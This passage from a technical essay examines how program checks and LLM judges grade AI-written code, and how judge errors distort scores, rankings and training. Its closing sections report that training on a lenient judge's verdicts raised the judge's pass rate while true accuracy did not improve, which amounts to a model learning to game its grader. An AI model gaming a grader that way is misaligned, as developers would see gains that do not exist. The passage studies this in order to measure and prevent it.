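A program can settle many of these questions without understanding the code. The simplest check looks up each name in an index of the platform's functions and settings. For example, `map` is not in the list of clauses for OpenACC's `parallel` directive, so the check rejects it however good the surrounding explanation is. The index must be specific to the platform, because a combined list of OpenACC and OpenMP clauses would contain `map`. The Android study found that a lookup can also miss a call that passes the wrong type of argument to a real method.

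A compiler checks the form of the whole program as well as its names. It would reject `map` here, but it would accept `copyin`, a real OpenACC clause that sends the array to the GPU without bringing the results back. To catch that mistake, someone has to run the program and compare the array with the result of the same calculation on the CPU.

Jouini's study of Terraform shows how such checks work in sequence. Each file goes through three stages, and a failure at one stage ends the process:

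1. Validation compares the file with the provider's rules and catches syntax errors, invented settings and invalid blocks.
2. Planning catches references that Terraform cannot resolve, such as a missing file.
3. The policy check tests whether the planned infrastructure meets the request. It can catch a valid component of the wrong type, such as an ordinary message-streaming cluster instead of a serverless one.

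The table shows where files from three models failed when the models had no documentation and one attempt at each of the 186 tasks.

| Model | Failed validation | Failed planning | Failed policy check | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 144 | 7 | 9 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 15 | 18 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 14 | 28 | 116 |

Validation caught 90% of the small Qwen model's failures but only 40% of GPT-5.4's. A grader that used only validation would have accepted 158 of GPT-5.4's files, 42 of which failed a later check. Adding the planning stage would have left 28 failures among 144 accepted files. As models learn a platform's names and settings, more of their remaining errors are failures to do what the user asked, and catching these requires a test written for the specific task.

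A file can also fail at a later stage after a model has fixed its first error. When GPT-4o had documentation and could correct its files, validation failures fell from 27 to 8, but policy failures rose from 9 to 14. Policy failures rose because more files reached the policy check, not because the files had become worse.

### When the test is wrong

Those 14 policy failures also show how a program check can reject good work. Labels that the request never mentioned caused 11 of them, and Jouini traced the other three to faults in the checks. Two policies contradicted themselves, and one looked for a value in the wrong place. So none of the 14 is clear evidence that GPT-4o had misunderstood the request.

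The planning stage had a similar problem. Four tasks with code for Lambda, an AWS service that runs small programs, failed in every test that allowed only one attempt, because the Terraform file referred to a zip file that was missing from the test environment. A human reviewer, or a good judge, might have seen that the Terraform code was sound.

Other oracles are too lenient. The quantum and Python benchmarks passed wrong programs because their checking code loaded the tests without running them. An OpenACC test can also pass the invalid answer, because C compilers generally ignore directives they do not recognise. If a tester forgets to switch on OpenACC support, both the `copy` line and the `map` line will compile, and the loop will run on the CPU and produce the right numbers.

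Hardware can hide a fault too. A program that uses `copyin` instead of `copy` may give the right result on a machine with shared memory, but it would fail on one with separate memories.

Developers can detect some faulty oracles by running them on solutions already known to be correct or wrong. For OpenACC, the wrong solutions should include one with an invalid clause and one with a valid clause that moves data in the wrong direction. If the oracle passes either of these, developers need to check the compiler settings and the hardware before grading anything else.

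### When no test is available

Running code may require equipment or permission that the grader does not have. An OpenACC compiler is enough to reject `map`, but testing the data transfer requires a suitable GPU. IBM's IMS runs on mainframes, and a game mod needs a copy of the game. Jouini notes that passing all three Terraform stages does not fully test a production system. A full test would set up the cloud components, which costs money and can expose problems that the plan does not show.

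For a poorly documented platform such as IMS, somebody must find out what correct behaviour is before writing the tests. Having a model write them doesn't remove this need, because the model may test for the wrong result, as the quantum study found.

When a program cannot be run, a name lookup and a syntax check can remove some wrong answers before a judge sees them. Rejecting those answers automatically is more reliable than giving the judge the check results, because the judge in the first OpenACC study sometimes disregarded such results. But the rejection rule must be narrow, because a correct program can fail if the compiler is faulty or a file is missing.

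Even when the platform is available, ordinary tests don't check whether an explanation is accurate or easy to follow, and they may not measure speed. If a program runs the `copy` line inside a loop that repeats a thousand times, it may move the array to the GPU and back a thousand times. The results would be correct, but a programmer would want to keep the array on the GPU between repetitions. A judge could catch this if it knew how OpenACC manages memory or if an expert's grading instructions mentioned it. A test with a time limit could also catch it.

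## What judge errors do to scores, rankings and training

When no program can check the answers, a developer may have to rank systems by the verdicts of an imperfect judge. The judge's errors usually leave the order intact if they affect every system equally, but they can put a worse system first if they don't.

### From wrong verdicts to a wrong score

Let p be a system's true accuracy, f the judge's false acceptance rate and r its false rejection rate. The judge passes two groups of answers: the correct ones it does not reject, p(1 − r), and the wrong ones it accepts, (1 − p)f. The observed pass rate q is their sum:

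q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − f − r)

If a judge accepts a fraction f of wrong answers and rejects a fraction r of correct ones, a system that is always wrong scores f, and each additional point of true accuracy adds 1 − f − r points to its score. The factor 1 − f − r is Youden's J, the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts.

A judge accepts some fraction f of wrong answers and rejects some fraction r of correct ones. If f and r are the same for every system and add up to less than 1, a better system still has a higher expected score, but the gap shrinks. For example, a judge that accepts 75% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones has J = 1 − f − r = 0.20. Two systems with true accuracies of 60% and 40% would then have expected scores of 87% and 83%. On a benchmark of 200 questions, the standard error of that four-point gap is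 about 3.6 points, so the worse system could score higher by chance.

If the share of wrong answers a judge accepts (f) and the share of correct answers it rejects (r) add up to 1, every system gets the same expected score. If they add up to more than 1, better systems get lower expected scores. The judge in the first OpenMP test accepted 58% of the broken files and rejected 61% of the valid ones. At those rates, a system that was always wrong would have scored 58%, and one that was always right would have scored 39%.

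### How the worse system can rank first

In the following constructed example, System A is tuned for a rare platform and writes code that the judge does not always recognise. System B is a general model that writes fluent answers, many of them wrong.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Correct answers the judge accepts | 75% | 90% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 30% | 70% |
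| Observed pass rate | 57% | 78% |

Out of 100 answers from A, the judge passes 45 of the 60 correct ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Out of 100 answers from B, it passes 36 of the 40 correct ones and 42 of the 60 wrong ones. B scores 21 points higher, although more than half of its passed answers are wrong.

Either kind of unequal error alone would have been enough to put A below B. If the judge accepted 90% of the correct answers from both systems, A would score 66%. If it instead accepted 70% of the wrong answers from both, A would score 73%. A comes first only if both error rates are the same, or nearly the same, for the two systems.

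Real judges do treat systems differently. In the harder of the two Verilog studies, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a larger share of gpt-oss-120b's modules than of Qwen 3 Coder's, both when the modules were correct and when they were wrong. If half of each system's modules had been correct, those acceptance rates would have given gpt-oss-120b a score of 63% and Qwen 3 Coder a score of 30%.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured such differences on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of questions from academic subjects. Two judges graded answers from two small models. The table gives J for each pair of judge and model.

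| Judge and subject | Gemma 3 12B's answers | Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B, mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Large, biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B, biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. A judge's preference for its own model family cannot fully explain this, because Mistral Large showed nearly the same gap as Gemma 4. In mathematics, the two systems' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put them 4.6 points apart, with their order reversed.

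### Correcting the score

Anyone who knows f and r can solve the formula for the true accuracy:

p = (q − f) / (1 − f − r)

This gives (0.57 − 0.30) / 0.45, or 60%, for System A and (0.78 − 0.70) / 0.20, or 40%, for System B. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in f and r. The method requires a judge that does better than guessing, since the denominator is otherwise zero or negative.

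The correction can make scores worse if f and r are estimated from answers or systems that don't match those being scored. Suppose a developer has experts label 100 answers from each system and pools the results. In the pooled sample, the judge accepts 54% of the wrong answers and rejects 19% of the correct ones. With these rates, the corrected accuracy is 11% for A and 89% for B. Both figures look possible, but the correction has widened the gap in the wrong direction from 21 points to 78.

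This happens because the correction divides any mismatch by J, which is small for a weak judge. In simulations, Fiedler gave the judge a J of 0.3 on one system and 0.6 on the other. Correcting both scores with shared error rates produced a larger average error than using the raw verdicts. In the biology test, a shared correction gave a confident estimate with the wrong sign.

The error rates also have to come from the domain being judged. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested how well judges decide whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. In one test, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.567 at separating true matches from false ones on general data and 0.477 on biomedical data, where 0.5 is chance. Error rates from everyday Python questions are therefore a poor guide to how a judge grades OpenACC.

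Researchers sometimes have to assume that a judge's error rates on labelled examples also hold for other data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether two reviews of a scientific paper made similar points. In a labelled set, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study used these rates to correct its estimates for 65,704 pairs, including pairs of human reviews, although the labelled set contained no pairs of human reviews. It describes the assumption as plausible but untested.

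### How many labels a correction needs

A weak judge also magnifies sampling error. Suppose experts look at 50 of System B's wrong answers and find that the judge accepted 70% of them. The standard error of that figure is about 6.5 points. Because J is 0.20, the standard error of the corrected accuracy is about 19 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 750 wrong answers. The experts could get about the same precision by grading 100 random answers from B and ignoring the judge.

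It is usually better to start from the experts' own pass rate and let the judge refine it. This method is called prediction-powered inference:

estimate = experts' pass rate on a sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose experts pass 43 of 100 answers from B. The judge passes 82 of the same answers but only 78% of all B's answers, so the sample was probably a little easier than average. Multiplying this 4-point gap by a weight λ of 0.28, which suits a judge this weak, lowers the estimate from 43% to about 42%. At such a low weight, the judge's wrong verdicts can do little damage to the estimate, but its correct ones also do little to improve it.

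*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) treats a judge as too poor to use if the squared correlation between its verdicts and human labels is below 0.2. In the constructed example, the squared correlation is about 0.06 for System B and just under 0.20 for System A, so the developer should rely on the experts.

### A correction tested on programming feedback

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tried a more elaborate correction in *Beyond Consensus*, a study led from the National University of Singapore. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged whether each piece was valid. Human experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models, and labelling five of those six sets took about 200 hours.

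Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but also accepted over 75% of the invalid feedback. They did so even though they had the test results and every model is familiar with Python, so this leniency isn't limited to rare platforms. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also rejected the most valid feedback, 16.2%. The problem was hard to see in agreement rates because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

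The correction applies the pass-rate formula to every pair of judge and system. The 14 judges and 14 systems give 196 observed pass rates. The 42 unknowns are the true accuracy of each system and two error rates for each judge. A regression estimates these by fitting the observed pass rates, with a penalty for departing from what the experts have established.

Without expert labels, the estimates were off by as much as 15.8 percentage points. Using expert labels for five systems to predict the sixth reduced the error to 1.2 points.

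That is less impressive than it sounds, because the six systems performed similarly. The share of valid feedback ranged from 86.5% to 95.4% across systems. Predicting that each system would match the average of the other five would have been off by an average of 2.3 percentage points.

The regression also assumes that a judge has the same error rates for every system. If this assumption is wrong, the score changes little when nearly all answers are correct. If 7.5% of the answers are wrong, a 40-point difference in the false acceptance rate moves the score by only 3 points. For System B, with 60% of its answers wrong, the same difference would move the score by 24 points. The study therefore shows that such a correction can work for similar, mostly correct systems, but it provides little evidence about whether the correction would work for a specialised platform where most answers may be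 wrong.

### Why more judges may not help

A panel of judges helps if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges accepts 30% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, at least two judges will accept 21.6% of wrong answers, and all three will accept 2.7%. If they all accept the same wrong answers, both figures are 30%.

Judges often make the same errors. On medical answers, the three language models in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* repeated another grader's errors about twice as often as they would if their errors were independent. The comparison accounts for general strictness or leniency, because the expected rate comes from other replies with the same criterion and correct label.

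The other grader was a model that returns only probabilities and writes no reasoning. On its 12 most confident errors, the language models still gave the same wrong verdict 32 times out of 36, when about 10 would be expected. Physicians had agreed unanimously on 11 of those 12 cases, so ambiguous labels do not explain most of the overlap. Shared training data might explain it, but the study could not separate this from other causes, such as grading conventions missing from the criteria.

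Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had three judges from different model families and of different sizes grade wrong programs written by Qwen3-1.7B. The judges accepted 44.5%, 60.0% and 25.7% of them. All three accepted the same wrong program in 16.4% of cases, 2.4 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Even a panel that passed a program only when all three judges accepted it would have passed about one wrong program in six.

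The overlap may be even greater for a rare platform, because documentation that is scarce in one model's training text is probably scarce in the others' too. This is an inference, as none of these studies used a rare platform.

Changing the voting rule helps somewhat. In the Singapore study, a simple majority of the 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When the researchers let any four judges veto a piece of feedback, the panel caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. But the researchers needed expert labels to find that four was the best number, and all 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback, so no voting rule could have caught it.

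There is also evidence in favour of large panels. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) found on four benchmarks of pairwise grading that a full panel gave better calibrated probabilities than a panel of only its most accurate members, provided that expert labels were used to convert the votes into probabilities. A weak judge can contribute information if someone has measured how it errs. The advantage might not extend to a plain majority vote.

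### Validating a judge with expert labels

The decision to use a judge at all depends on expert labels, as do the corrections and the voting rules. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for that decision. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test then leaves out one person at a time and checks whether that person or the judge agrees better with the remaining people. Because a judge is much cheaper, it can pass if it does about as well as the people it would replace. On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with some prompt.

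Experts on a rare platform may not have time to label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that requirement. Each item still needs at least three labels, but they can come from different people. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random set of items, and three human labels for each.
2. Replace one of the three labels with the judge's.
3. Compare how well the labels agree before and after the replacement.
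4. Repeat this many times. The judge passes if at least 95% of the draws stay within an allowed loss.

By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10% relative to its starting value. If the experts' chance-corrected agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40. Disagreement may then rise to at most 0.44, so agreement may fall to no lower than 0.56.

About 100 items were often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues tried 18 judges on 20 datasets, and 35.3% of the 201 combinations they tested passed. When each judge used its best prompt, 47.3% passed. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task, so the test is worth repeating for each new domain. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, since otherwise there is little shared judgement for the model to match.

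Passing such a test does not show that a judge catches errors. In one validation sample in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels in 102 of 105 cases on whether a response described its own work faithfully. It had called every response faithful, so it missed all three that were not, a false acceptance rate of 100%.

For estimating how often a judge accepts wrong answers, the number of wrong answers in the sample matters more than the sample's total size. Google's Chrome for Developers guide, *Build an expert judge*, recommends that experts label 30 to 50 samples and explain their reasons. This helps developers find faults in the judge's instructions. But if only ten of the samples are wrong and the judge accepts seven of them, the true false acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

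One way to find more errors with the same effort is to check cases where two judges disagree. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed finance models, used DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 to grade the same 3,000 responses, and they disagreed on 252. A human labelled all of these and another 252 on which the judges agreed, then weighted the two groups by how common they were. The agreed cases are necessary because two judges can share an error. DeepSeek matched the human on 91.4% of verdicts and Claude on 90.0%. These rates alone don't show that DeepSeek tended to reject answers the human accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers the human rejected.

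The choice of labellers matters too. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared several judges with two groups who rated the same items. The judges' correlation with three experts ranged from 0.133 to 0.550, but with five crowd workers it never exceeded 0.053. Votes from ordinary users would probably help little in validating a judge of OpenACC code.

Experts disagree on some items, and pooling their ratings into a single label hides which ones. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, recommend that software engineering studies group items by how much the human raters agree, and compare the judge with a held-out rater within each group. Low agreement between the judge and that rater is less worrying on items that divide the experts than on items where they are unanimous.

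The experts should label a random sample of answers that nobody has used to tune the judge's prompt. Otherwise the judge's measured error rates will be lower than its error rates on new answers.

### Choosing among several answers

Developers also use judges to pick the best of several answers from one system, a method called best-of-N selection. This improves the result if the judge can tell right from wrong. Otherwise, the judge's pass rate rises much faster than the true accuracy.

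For example, a random answer from System B passes the judge 78% of the time and is right 40% of the time. If B writes four independent answers and the developer keeps one that the judge accepts, the pass rate rises to nearly 100%. But only 36 of every 78 accepted answers are right, so the true accuracy rises to just 46%.

The effect is worse when a system cannot produce a correct answer, because each additional candidate gives the judge another chance to accept a wrong one. With 16 independent candidates, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers will accept at least one of them more than 99% of the time. A judge that accepts only 5% will do so 56% of the time.

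Zhou measured this on 120 recent Python problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem and also judged them, and hidden tests determined which programs worked. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points. When the judge chose among 16, the gap grew to 58.8 points, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

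A larger judge from the same family, Qwen3-8B, reduced the gap to 37.8 points. The gap fell to 22.7 points when this judge had to commit to its own solution before comparing it with the candidate. The same instruction made the small judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

Selection made the code here look much better than it was, although it did not make the code worse. A developer who trusted the judge would have reported a large improvement that did not exist.

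A better-designed selection method can succeed. *ExPairT-LLM* (2025) groups programs that behave alike and has a model compare them in pairs. It raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 18.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 32.8% for o1-mini. The tests used common code benchmarks, and no experiment seems to have measured selection on a rare platform.

### Training on a judge's verdicts

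Training can amplify a judge's errors more than selection does, because the system learns to produce whatever the judge accepts. In Zhou's main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each school mathematics question in a set and judged them without a reference. Training then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy had gone from 21% to 20%.

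A control run used the same method but rewarded answers that matched the known solution. The judge's pass rate then stayed in line with accuracy, which rose by about three points. So the judge's verdicts, not the training method, caused the inflation.

Other judges also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers after the last round of training than before it. Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%, and Gemma-3-12B's rose from 76% to 92%. Longer answers do not explain the increase, since the accepted wrong answers became shorter on average. In a second experiment, which trained Gemma, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs, and there the answers did become longer.

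The pass-rate formula shows which systems are most at risk. The gap between the judge's score and the true accuracy is:

q − p = (1 − p)f − pr

Since f cannot exceed 1, the gap is at most 1 − p, the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length. When the model could reason, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap after training was under 9 points. The gap can be much larger on a rare platform. GPT-4o wrote valid calls to rare cloud functions only 38.58% of the time, so a judge could overstate its success by up to 61 points.

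In mathematics, having the judge write down its own answer before comparing almost removed the problem. The judge accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers when the prompt only told it to recompute the result, and 1.2% when it had to write its own answer first. But this judge could solve 93% of the questions, and each answer was a single number. A judge that does not know a platform has no such answer to write down, and correct programs can differ in every line. Running the code is the safer source of rewards where possible.

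False rejections matter in training too. Suppose a training pair contains one correct and one wrong program, and the judge grades each separately. The pair trains the model to prefer the correct program if the judge accepts that program and rejects the wrong one, which has a probability of (1 − r)(1 − f). It trains the model to prefer the wrong program if both verdicts are mistaken, which has a probability of r × f. The second outcome is more likely than the first exactly when f + r is greater than 1, which is also when the ranking of systems reverses.

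With the error rates of the judge in the first OpenMP test, 35% of pairs with one valid and one broken file would train the system to prefer the broken file, and only 16% would train it to prefer the valid one. The other pairs would have no effect, because both files would get the same verdict. If a system performs so poorly on a platform that both programs are wrong, every pair with differing verdicts trains it to prefer the wrong program that the judge accepted.
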